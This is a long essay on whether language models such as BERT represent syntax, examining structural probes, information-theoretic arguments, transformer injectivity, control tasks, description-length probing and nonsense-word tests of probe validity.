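The readings of Devitt and Rey raise a different difficulty, which is clearest when the probe makes an error. Suppose the tree recovered for the running sentence attaches "rust" to "cabinet". Devitt would say that the sentence itself has a structure in which "keys" is the subject, so the tree is wrong. The error is BERT's only if one of BERT's states already had the content that "cabinet" is the subject. Otherwise it comes from the matrix, which researchers fitted to a limited set of sentences, or from the annotation scheme. The notion of a subject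 entered the experiment through the annotators' trees, so the probe's output alone gives no reason to credit BERT with it. On Rey's view, the sentence has no structure to check the tree against. The standard has to come from the minds of English speakers, and one would need to explain why a model's states should be judged by it.

The probe therefore supports the claim only on the weakest readings of "represent." On the stronger readings, either the conclusion would be the same whatever the probe scored, or the score is irrelevant to it.

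### Readings that mix the families

An argument that goes through a list of readings can fail if the list leaves one out. At least two more candidate readings straddle the distinction between content and vehicle, and both look less trivial than most of those in the table.

One of them combines structure with use. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a match in structure between a model's internal states and something in the world does not by itself give those states content, but can do so if the match plays an appropriate role. In the firm with six employees, the match plays no such role, because nobody uses the reporting lines in a way that depends on their matching a sentence. That would begin to change if a clerk used the staff directory to look up which word is the subject. The paper's argument concerns entities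 in the world, so applying it to syntax trees is an extension, though a natural one.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, similarly holds that a relation between two vehicles represents a relation between two things only if some operation uses the first relation. For the probe, the vehicles are the hidden states for "keys" and "rust", and the relation is the distance between them after the matrix has transformed them. On this condition, the distance represents the dependency link only if some operation in the model uses it. Shape matters on this view, as in the vehicle family, and so does standing for something, as in the content family.

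Mallory also argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle or format. A network may contain several, much as a natural language contains both words that refer to objects and whole sentences, which do a different job. This is a problem for any table of verdicts on "linguistic structure". A model might encode whether the subject is singular or plural as a direction in its hidden states, keep track of open phrases in some other format, and have no format for the scope of a negation. The question of whether it represents syntax would then have no single answer on any reading.

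The other candidate comes from a debate about tacit knowledge. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker has a separate disposition for each sentence. Another has a state for each name and a state for each predicate, and combines them. Both understand every sentence, so we can't tell them apart by testing them on those sentences. Martin Davies proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the rule for a name if a single state helps explain how the speaker understands all ten sentences containing that name. Damage would then affect the two speakers differently. If the state for one name were destroyed, the second speaker would lose ten sentences together, whereas the first could lose them one at a time.

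Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. For agreement, the question would be whether a model has a single state for plural subjects that determines the verb form whichever noun is the subject, or has learned the verb form separately for "keys", "cabinets" and every other noun. Davies's criterion distinguishes these cases, but tracking does not, because a probe could find the subject's number in both. The criterion does not require symbols, or that the state be about the subject, and an untrained network would presumably fail it. It would take an experiment to find out whether a given trained model meets it for a given rule of syntax.

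One could fairly object that this is no longer a reading of "represents". Davies describes a causal structure behind an ability, and a philosopher who reserves the word for states with content could accept every finding about that structure and still say that the model represents nothing. But the vehicle family already uses the word without requiring content, so only those who do require it can raise this objection.

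Philosophers of science also use "represent" in a sense that has less to do with hidden states, as when a map represents a city or a climate model represents the climate. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model as a whole represents, in this sense, a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed, rather than the structure of natural languages. Other philosophers think that a language model can serve as a model of an E-language, Chomsky's term for a language regarded as something external to speakers, but that linguists still have to supply the theory. This dispute is about how makers and users relate the whole system to what it represents, so a structural probe would not settle it.

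One might also ask the model to draw a sentence's syntax tree. Futrell and Mahowald do not think a model must pass such a metalinguistic task to count as having learned grammar, arguing that the question would confuse many fluent speakers.

### Do the verdicts follow?

The fact that a hidden state is a list of numbers, none of which is a noun phrase, does not show that a network contains no written-out tree. A parser running on a laptop keeps a tree in memory even though the memory chips hold only electric charges, and we say the tree is there because of how the program reads and changes those charges. To conclude that a network has no symbols, one has to show that no legitimate higher-level description of it includes any. Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose 1988 dilemma is the usual starting point for this argument, left room for a network that implements a symbolic system.

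The undecided rows are undecided partly because philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. Some theories would make Devitt's reading testable. Teleological theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, hold that a state's content depends on what earlier states of its kind did that caused them to be preserved. Natural selection is usually what preserves them, but for a network, training might do so. Suppose that one component of the hidden state for "keys" correlates with plural subjects, and that training strengthened the weights behind it because it improved the prediction of verbs. The component would then have the function of indicating the subject's number, and it would misrepresent the number whenever it indicated the wrong one. The claim would be neither trivially true nor trivially false, since a trained network could have such a function but a network with random weights would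 not.

An old problem for this proposal is that a state's history may fit more than one account of what it represents. A frog snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets flicked past it. Its visual state could represent flies or small dark moving things, and the frog's ancestors would have survived equally well on either description. Similarly, training may reward a component for indicating the number of the subject or for indicating whichever noun usually settles the verb form, and in most sentences the two coincide. Sentences with attractors can distinguish some of these candidates, but not two grammars that pick out the same word under different names. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, goes further and doubts that human grammar is the right analogy for BERT.

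Millière and Buckner's survey of philosophical disputes about language models instead distinguishes a loose use of "representation", which a mere correlation can satisfy, from a more substantial one. This difference in strength suggests that one could start with a correlation and add requirements until the claim became informative. Buder-Gröndahl's two families complicate this because the added requirements can be of two kinds. One can require that the state be about the sentence, so that it can be wrong, or that the state itself have the structure. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, as the list of numbers and the six-person firm show. The mixed readings combine both requirements, so a probe alone is not enough to support them.

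The table supports Buder-Gröndahl's claim that an informative middle ground is hard to find, but it does not show that there is none. His criticism applies best to a writer who reports a probing result and then, without acknowledging the shift, describes what the model takes the grammatical subject to be.

Most published claims about syntax in hidden states belong in the two rows marked "true", since most of the evidence comes from probing. Those rows are trivial only if any method of recovery or any function is allowed. Hewitt and Manning allowed only a single matrix for all sentences. The table's definitions of tracking and mapping don't explain why a matrix should count and a more powerful function should not.

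## Why is the claim true of almost any network if decoding is enough?

The most liberal version of the tracking reading lets a probe be any function, not just a single matrix of the kind Hewitt and Manning fitted. A model then represents a sentence's tree if some function, however complicated, turns its hidden states into that tree. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument that, on this reading, we know whether a model represents the tree before examining the model.

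### The data-processing argument

Researchers often describe a probe as a way to find out how much information hidden states carry about a linguistic property. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, called mutual information. Let T be the property (a part of speech, say, or a whole tree) and R the hidden states. The entropy H(T) measures in bits how uncertain T is before we look at anything, and H(T | R) measures how uncertain it remains once we know R. Mutual information is the difference:

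I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Once training has fixed the weights, the hidden states are a deterministic function f of the sentence S. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function to a signal cannot increase the information the signal carries about anything else:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Anyone who can work out something about the tree from the hidden states can also work it out from the sentence, by first computing the hidden states.

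Now suppose that f is injective, meaning that it never gives two different sentences the same states. Then an inverse function f⁻¹ leads from the states back to the sentence, and the inequality applies to that step too:

I(T; S) = I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) ≤ I(T; f(S))

Together the two inequalities imply that the hidden states hold exactly as much information about the tree as the string of words does. The derivation doesn't depend on training, so f could be BERT, a copy of BERT with random weights, or a list that assigns each sentence a different number.

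Mutual information doesn't count what a model adds to a bare string by having learned English, because it is defined by the true distribution of sentences and trees. In effect, it measures what an ideal observer who already knew how English pairs the two could infer, and a model's knowledge of English would not help that observer.

### Four sentences

If two of four equally likely sentences have a plural subject and the other two have a singular one, the uncertainty about the subject's number is exactly one bit.

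| Sentence | Subject | Arbitrary code | Trained state (invented) | Second noun only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet rust. | plural | 1 | 0.9 | cabinet |
| The key to the cabinet rusts. | singular | 2 | −1.0 | cabinet |
| The keys to the cabinets rust. | plural | 3 | 1.1 | cabinets |
| The key to the cabinets rusts. | singular | 4 | −0.8 | cabinets |
| **Information about number** | | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

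The string carries one bit about grammatical number, because the sentence determines whether its subject is plural. The arbitrary code also carries one bit, since code 3 always stands for the third sentence, whose subject is plural. The next column represents one entry of a trained model's hidden state, which is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, so it also carries one bit. The function in the last column loses information. "Cabinet" could come from either of two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so the uncertainty is still one bit.

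The rule "plural if above zero" gets all four trained states right, but no single cut-off gets more than three of the four code numbers right. Mutual information doesn't measure this difference.

The liberal reading also does not favour grammatical properties over arbitrary ones. Suppose we divide the sentences into two pairs by tossing coins and call one pair blue. The code and the trained state each carry one bit about whether a sentence is blue, just as they do about the subject's number. So if a model represents the subject's number on the liberal reading, it also represents whether the sentence is blue.

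### Do transformers keep sentences apart?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed, without proving it, that BERT is injective, meaning that every contextual vector is unique. They called the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and because even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never coincide. These arguments make the assumption plausible but don't prove it. A network that gave every sentence the zero vector would also map countably many sentences into an uncountable space, and a network's vectors are not independent random draws. Some parts of a transformer do merge different inputs. For example, layer normalization gives the same output if we add the same number to every entry of a vector.

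*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that any two different prompts (input texts) produce different hidden states at the last token of a decoder language model, with probability one over the random initial weights. This holds both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. Each component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts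 differ in the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the layers, so that the state is just that token's input vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that fail to separate at least one pair still form a set of measure zero.

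Nikolaou and colleagues show that a training step of gradient descent cannot move a region of weights with positive volume into one of these exceptional sets. The step is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones, and it can stretch or bend the region but cannot flatten it into a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and gradient descent (on batches of any size) with step sizes between 0 and 1. The activation functions must be real-analytic, which allows GELU but not ReLU. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), treats each layer separately and extends the result to Adam, a more elaborate optimizer, as long as the arithmetic is exact. The extended result does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common in practice.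 Both proofs concern decoders, so injectivity is still an assumption for BERT, though a reasonable one.

Real computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested for collisions. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. When von Strauss rounded the activations to four bits instead, a few collisions appeared, mostly in deeper layers.

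Some different prompts must produce the same state, because a computer can store only a limited number of states. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. A sentence of twenty tokens needs only about 340 bits, so this limit doesn't affect the argument about syntax.

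Individual components still map different vectors to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that this is compatible with invertibility because a transformer is invertible on sequences of tokens, though not on arbitrary vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that carries out the inversion. It needs access to the model and the hidden states of every position at some layer. Starting with the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of twenty tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average.

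### A probe that contains a parser

SIPIT illustrates the problem with the liberal reading. It can recover a sentence from GPT-2's hidden states, and an ordinary parser can then parse that sentence. Together they form a function from hidden states to trees, so they count as a probe, and this probe is exactly as accurate as the parser. It would work just as well on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, because the theorem covers untrained networks too and the parser supplies all the grammar.

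Under the liberal reading, the claim that a decoder represents syntax is trivially true. No experiment could count against it, because a failed probe would only show that someone had chosen the wrong function. Nikolaou and colleagues draw the same conclusion, writing that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing." On this reading, the polar probe's wrong trees for sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big" are not evidence about the model. Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing. But because injectivity already guarantees that the information is there, finding it with a probe shows nothing new.

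The usual check, comparing the trained network with an untrained one, doesn't help here. If both networks are injective, their states hold the same amount of information about the tree, so any gap researchers measure must come from a difference in something else.

A narrower claim, that a decoder's state for "keys" records which verb "keys" depends on, is false because the verb comes later. But the architecture makes that claim false of every decoder, trained or not.

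Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect probe gives insight into language but none into the representations. For example, suppose we use perfect probes to measure how much more a hidden state reveals about a word's part of speech than the word alone does. The difference is how much the rest of the sentence helps to decide whether "rust" is a noun or a verb, and it is the same for every injective model.

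They also advise researchers to use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the mutual information. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked in 2019 whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has "just learned the task". The information-theoretic account makes no distinction between the two, because it defines probing as estimating mutual information. One could just as well take this as a reason to reject the definition.

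### What probes find in untrained networks

A theorem about perfect probes may have little bearing on the imperfect ones that people train, but those also do surprisingly well on networks that have learned nothing. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with networks whose weights were left at their random initial values. The probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 options, and its supertag, from 1,327. A supertag specifies how a word can combine with its neighbours, so a sentence's supertags nearly determine its parse.

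As a baseline, Zhang and Bowman gave each word the tag it had most often in the labelled data. They also repeated the experiment with less labelled data for the probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best trained language model in the last column.

| Labelled data for the probe | Task | Most frequent tag | Untrained network, layer 1 | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Part of speech | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
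| All | Supertag | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 10% | Supertag | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network is only three points behind the trained model on parts of speech and eight points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network does worse than the baseline, while the trained model loses little on parts of speech and about nine points on supertags.

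Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network passes along the identity of neighbouring words in scrambled form, and that a probe with enough data memorizes which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a hidden state, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. So the random network does well on tags because it keeps different sentences distinct, much like the arbitrary code in the toy case. Zhang and Bowman concluded that trained networks must offer something more than word identity, since probes on them are worse at naming nearby words but better at predicting tags.

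These networks were recurrent, not transformers, and the tasks concerned labels for single words. Hewitt and Manning's untrained recurrent layer gave a similar result for whole trees, though the trees decoded from it were mostly simple chains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the wider problem. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses of a brain scan found "social emotions" in a dead salmon. Probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So can some causal analyses, which have their own triviality theorem. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes. For probes, the obvious alternative is that the network merely preserved its input.

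This worry could apply to a lot of the evidence. Graichen and colleagues counted 147 studies of syntax that use probes. Most of them restrict the probe in some way, and their results may well be informative because of that restriction. But the worry does apply when someone cites such a result only to show that the information is "there".

### Ease of extraction

The natural reply is that it matters whether someone with finite data and limited computing power can extract the information, not just whether it is present in Shannon's sense. The blogger lydianottingham repeats an example from Xu and colleagues. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt an encrypted text, but for practical purposes the plain text is far more informative about its topic.

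Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, illustrate this with arithmetic. A mathematical problem determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense the question already contains all the information about the answer. Training cannot add to that information, but it can make the answer easier to compute. Similarly, a parser is useful even though it gives an ideal observer no new information, and a hidden state could be useful in the same way.

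Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply in part. They grant that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they urge others to define ease of extraction more rigorously, but do not attempt this themselves. Their own measurements show why a definition is needed. They probed multilingual BERT in eleven languages, trying 50 probes for each estimate, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. If contextual vectors are unique, they determine the word, so they cannot hold less information about its part of speech than the word does. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained after the probe had seen BERT's vectors, compared with 0.23 for fastText. They attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite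 training set. Their estimates of information therefore depended partly on how easily a probe could learn.

I think the reply is correct, but it changes the claim.

The claim that some function recovers the tree doesn't specify the kind of function or the number of examples used to fit it. If a claim does specify these, its truth can depend on them. For example, a probe on the states of Zhang and Bowman's untrained network beats the most-frequent-tag baseline for parts of speech by about four points when fitted to all the labelled data, but falls seven points below the baseline when fitted to 1% of it. The network is the same in both cases, and on the liberal reading it represents parts of speech in both, because a suitable function exists whether or not anyone has enough data to find it.

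Someone who uses the 1% result to deny that the untrained network represents parts of speech has therefore given up the liberal reading, on which a network represents whatever some probe can recover from it. This is sensible, because the new claim can be false. By the same standard, for instance, trained networks are worse than untrained ones at representing neighbouring words. But they can't then return to the liberal reading when a powerful probe succeeds on a trained model and a simple one fails.

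The new claim also needs a reason for its limits. In the toy case, the trained state looked easier to read than the arbitrary code because a single cut-off separates the plural sentences from the singular ones. But in the code, all the plural sentences have odd numbers and all the singular ones have even numbers, so a decoder that can test whether a number is odd can read the code just as easily. Any measure of ease therefore has to specify the decoder.

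## Can limits on the probe make the claim informative?

Any limit on the probe makes "the model represents syntax" a claim that could be false, but researchers then need a reason to choose that limit over another. Most have started by asking how much of a probe's success the probe could have achieved on its own.

### Random labels for comparison

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with *control tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real ones and in about the same proportions. "Keys" might always be tagged as a preposition and "rust" as an adverb. English grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy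 on the random ones.

For dependency trees, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, so that it always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. By chance, this could correctly attach "keys" to "rust" in the running sentence. These are some of their results for layer 1 of ELMo, in per cent. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by putting a single matrix between their hidden states.

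| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

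On parts of speech, the linear probe and the large multilayer probe are equally accurate. But the multilayer probe also learns almost all of the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe's hidden layer to ten units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of limiting probes, did not reliably help.

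For trees, the choice of probe is harder because the most selective probe misses links that a less selective one finds. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot access some of ELMo's information about trees. Using only the most selective probe therefore leaves that information out.

Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's layer 1, 96.6% on layer 2 and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer, so by accuracy layer 2 was barely better than the untrained layer. But layer 2 had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for layer 1 and 20.6 for the untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 and on the untrained layer rely more on word identity, which is harder to recover from layer 2.

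This is plausible, but it means that selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The same linear probe learned about 76% of the random tags from the untrained layer and 65% from layer 2. A layer that perfectly encoded both the part of speech and the word itself would get a poor selectivity score, because the probe could use the word's identity to predict its random tag. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* encountered this problem with a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the faulty assumption that random labels isolate what the probe contributes.

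Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks. A control task labels "love" as a noun every time or a verb every time, though in English the word can be either, so the best possible model for the task only memorizes each word's label. They instead compare hidden states with a degraded version of the same states, such as the word's identity alone. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that later work showed the two criteria to be nearly equivalent in theory and in practice. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

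*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages (2025)* still uses the original control task design, applying it to part-of-speech tags. But a control task rules out only the shortcut it was built around, so *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of interpretability research, goes too far in presenting high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)*, for example, probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and early positions succeed more often than late ones. The likely shortcut is therefore position, which a control based on word types would miss, so one of the paper's controls gives every position a fixed random label and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

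### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a cost. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a corpus, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, a choice among 45 tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits per word. With a shared probe, a tag to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a tag to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.015. Bob doesn't have the probe, though, so Alice has to pay for that too:

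description length = bits for the probe + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of word i and hᵢ its hidden state. A large probe that memorizes has to earn back its size.

Voita and Titov computed the description length in two ways. Their variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. A weight takes few bits if its exact value doesn't matter, and training prunes units whose weights take more bits than they save on the labels. In their online code, Alice sends only labels. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed, both parties train the same probe on them, and she uses that probe to send the next batch in fewer bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until she has sent all the labels. The online code is shorter when the probe learns from few examples, because it can then compress the early batches better.

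The table shows the variational code's results for ELMo, with a probe that starts with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The online code gave similar results. Encoding the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
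| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but its description length is far greater for the random tags. On layer 1, pruning left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov also varied the probe's size and depth. In eight of ten settings, accuracy on layer 0 wrongly favoured the random tags, whereas description length favoured the real ones in all ten.

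Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. With the online code, labelling the relations between pairs of linked words took 175 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 106 from the random copy and 74 from the trained model. They compare compression ratios (6.4, 10.5 and 15.1) and conclude that the random copy gets at most half of the trained model's gain from context. Measured in bits saved, it gets about two thirds. Training clearly helps by either measure, but how much it helps depends on which one is used.

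Description length still depends on the form of probe that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and, for the variational code, on which weights they agree to count as likely. If they had agreed on probes that test for odd numbers, the arbitrary code from the toy case would take very few bits to use. The ten settings do not test this dependence, since all ten were ordinary neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

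Information theorists have a partial answer. If Alice can send any program in a general-purpose programming language, the choice of language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the data grow. But allowing any program brings back the liberal reading. An injective network's hidden states determine the sentence, so Alice could send a single program that recovers the sentence and parses it. With enough labelled data, that program would add almost nothing to the description length per label, and the random network would look as good as the trained one. Description length separates the two networks only because researchers use limited data and a limited class of probes.

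### Fixing the family of functions

The theory of usable information, due to Xu and colleagues, makes the choice of decoder explicit. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied it to language models. One first chooses a family V of functions, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(T | R) is then the uncertainty, in bits, that the best function in V leaves about the property T after reading the hidden state R. The usable information is

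I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the data-processing argument applies again. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information.

If V contains only the functions that choose one cut-off and assign a probability to each side of it, the trained state in the toy case carries one usable bit about number, because a cut-off at zero separates singular from plural. For the arbitrary code, the best cut-off separates one sentence from the other three. That leaves about 0.69 bits of uncertainty, so the code carries only about 0.31 usable bits about number. The measure also distinguishes number from an arbitrary property. If the coin tosses had picked out the first two sentences as "blue", the trained state would carry only about 0.31 usable bits about being blue, and the arbitrary code would carry one.

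Hewitt and colleagues added a way to measure what a hidden state contributes beyond a baseline B, such as the word's vector without context:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In practice, one probe gets the baseline and the hidden state side by side, another gets the baseline and a block of zeros, and the difference between their scores is the estimate. The more common method trains one probe on the hidden state alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts, which can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a hidden state encoded only whether an ambiguous word like "rust" is a noun or a verb in its sentence, and nothing about words whose part of speech never varies. A probe on it would do worse than a probe on the bare words, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the hidden state contains exactly the information that context adds.

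With linear classifiers as V, the common method gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for ELMo's layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information already in the input. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the part missing from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers. For dependency labels, conditioning only narrowed the differences between layers.

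The definition does not specify V. Hewitt and colleagues write that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory, and they deliberately make no claim about which family is correct. Usable information also does not depend on how many examples it takes to find the best function in V, while description length does. The two measures could therefore give different results for Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, whose probe did well with all the labelled data and poorly with 1% of it.

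### A parser with the same matrix

Even a fixed family of functions can leave the result open. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a dependency parser that uses exactly the same function, a distance between hidden states given by one matrix B. Only the training objective differed. The structural probe tries to match the tree distance between every pair of words. The parser minimizes

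(total length of the links in the annotated tree) − (total length of the shortest tree)

with lengths measured by the current B. This is zero when the annotated tree is already the shortest one, and the parser does not care about distances between words that aren't linked.

"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" compares a structural probe with a parser, both trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered a larger share of links (UUAS) in seven of the languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had a higher rank correlation of distances in all nine.

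The running sentence shows how this can happen. If a matrix put every linked pair of words at distance 1 and every other pair at distance 2, the spanning tree would be perfect. But "The", "to", "the" and "cabinet" would all be at distance 2 from "rust", although the true distances are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the rank correlation for "rust" would be about 0.75. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues built a tree from the predicted distances and measured distances along it, the difference between the two methods almost vanished, averaging 0.0006 in the parser's favour.

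"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" compares the structural probe with a parser that has the same number of parameters and draws on the same functions, so no limit on complexity can decide between them. One reviewer objected that the parser has the tree constraint built into its training, so it can't show that trees emerged on their own. The paper replies that the structural probe also learns from annotated trees, only converted into distances. It tentatively recommends UUAS, the share of the tree's links that a probe recovers, and places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a new metric. Choosing between the probes requires deciding whether having the tree means having its links or its distances, and BERT's hidden states don't settle that.

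### Nonsense words

Limits on the probe do not remove clues in the text. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", a reader could guess without parsing the sentence that the keys do the rusting, because keys are metal. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested how much probes depend on such clues by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English test sentences with invented words that had the same grammatical form, which left the trees unchanged. These are called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. The sentence about the keys might become "The glorps to the straff plim", in which "glorps" is still the subject.

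They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both kinds, using the large versions of three models. For the structural probe, they compared rank correlations with a baseline that ignores the words and builds, for each sentence length, a tree from the most frequent links:

- BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a loss of 53%.
- RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017, a loss of 77%.
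- GPT-2 fell to 0.580, below the 0.584 that one gets by linking each word to the next.

With the parser-style probe, the three models' UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline of context-free word vectors with position information, so much of what the probes recover from BERT remains when word meaning is removed.

The paper rightly draws no conclusion about the models' knowledge of syntax, because the drop may come from the probe, which was trained only on ordinary sentences and may have learned to use meaning where it could. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that word predictability hardly affected their probes, but their sentences used real words. Tokenization may also explain part of GPT-2's poor result. Where a model splits a word into several tokens, the Jabberwocky study used the hidden state of the first token. Models probably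 split invented words more often than real ones, and in a decoder the first token's state cannot reflect the ending that marks a word as plural or as a verb.

The baselines' high scores suggest that the task is easy. A six-word sentence has only 1,296 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by learning which trees are typical. If the links also have directions and labels, there are over a billion possible trees even for five words.

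### Probing a model and asking it

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give a recent example of careful use of a limited probe, although the property they study, which words a reader emphasizes, is not syntactic. Their labels have three levels of emphasis. The table gives percentage accuracy on these labels, mostly for Qwen3.8 27B, a decoder with about 28 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
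| Each word's most frequent label, no model | 62.0 |
| Linear probe on the embedding layer (no context) | 62.9 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7 |
| Asking the model, no examples | 58.6 |
| Asking the model, 500 examples in the prompt | 62.0 |
| Recurrent classifier on random word vectors | 66.6 |
| Recurrent classifier on the embedding layer | 66.5 |
| Recurrent classifier on Qwen3.8 27B's hidden states | 67.8 |

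The linear probe finds information in the contextual states beyond word identity. When prompted, the model does no better than a lookup table of words, though its answers do reflect some context. On words that are emphasized in some sentences and not in others, the prompted model scored 0.63 at separating the two cases, compared with 0.69 for the probe, 0.52 for the embedding layer and 0.5 for chance. Recalibrating the model's answers on 500 labelled utterances raised its accuracy only to 62.3%.

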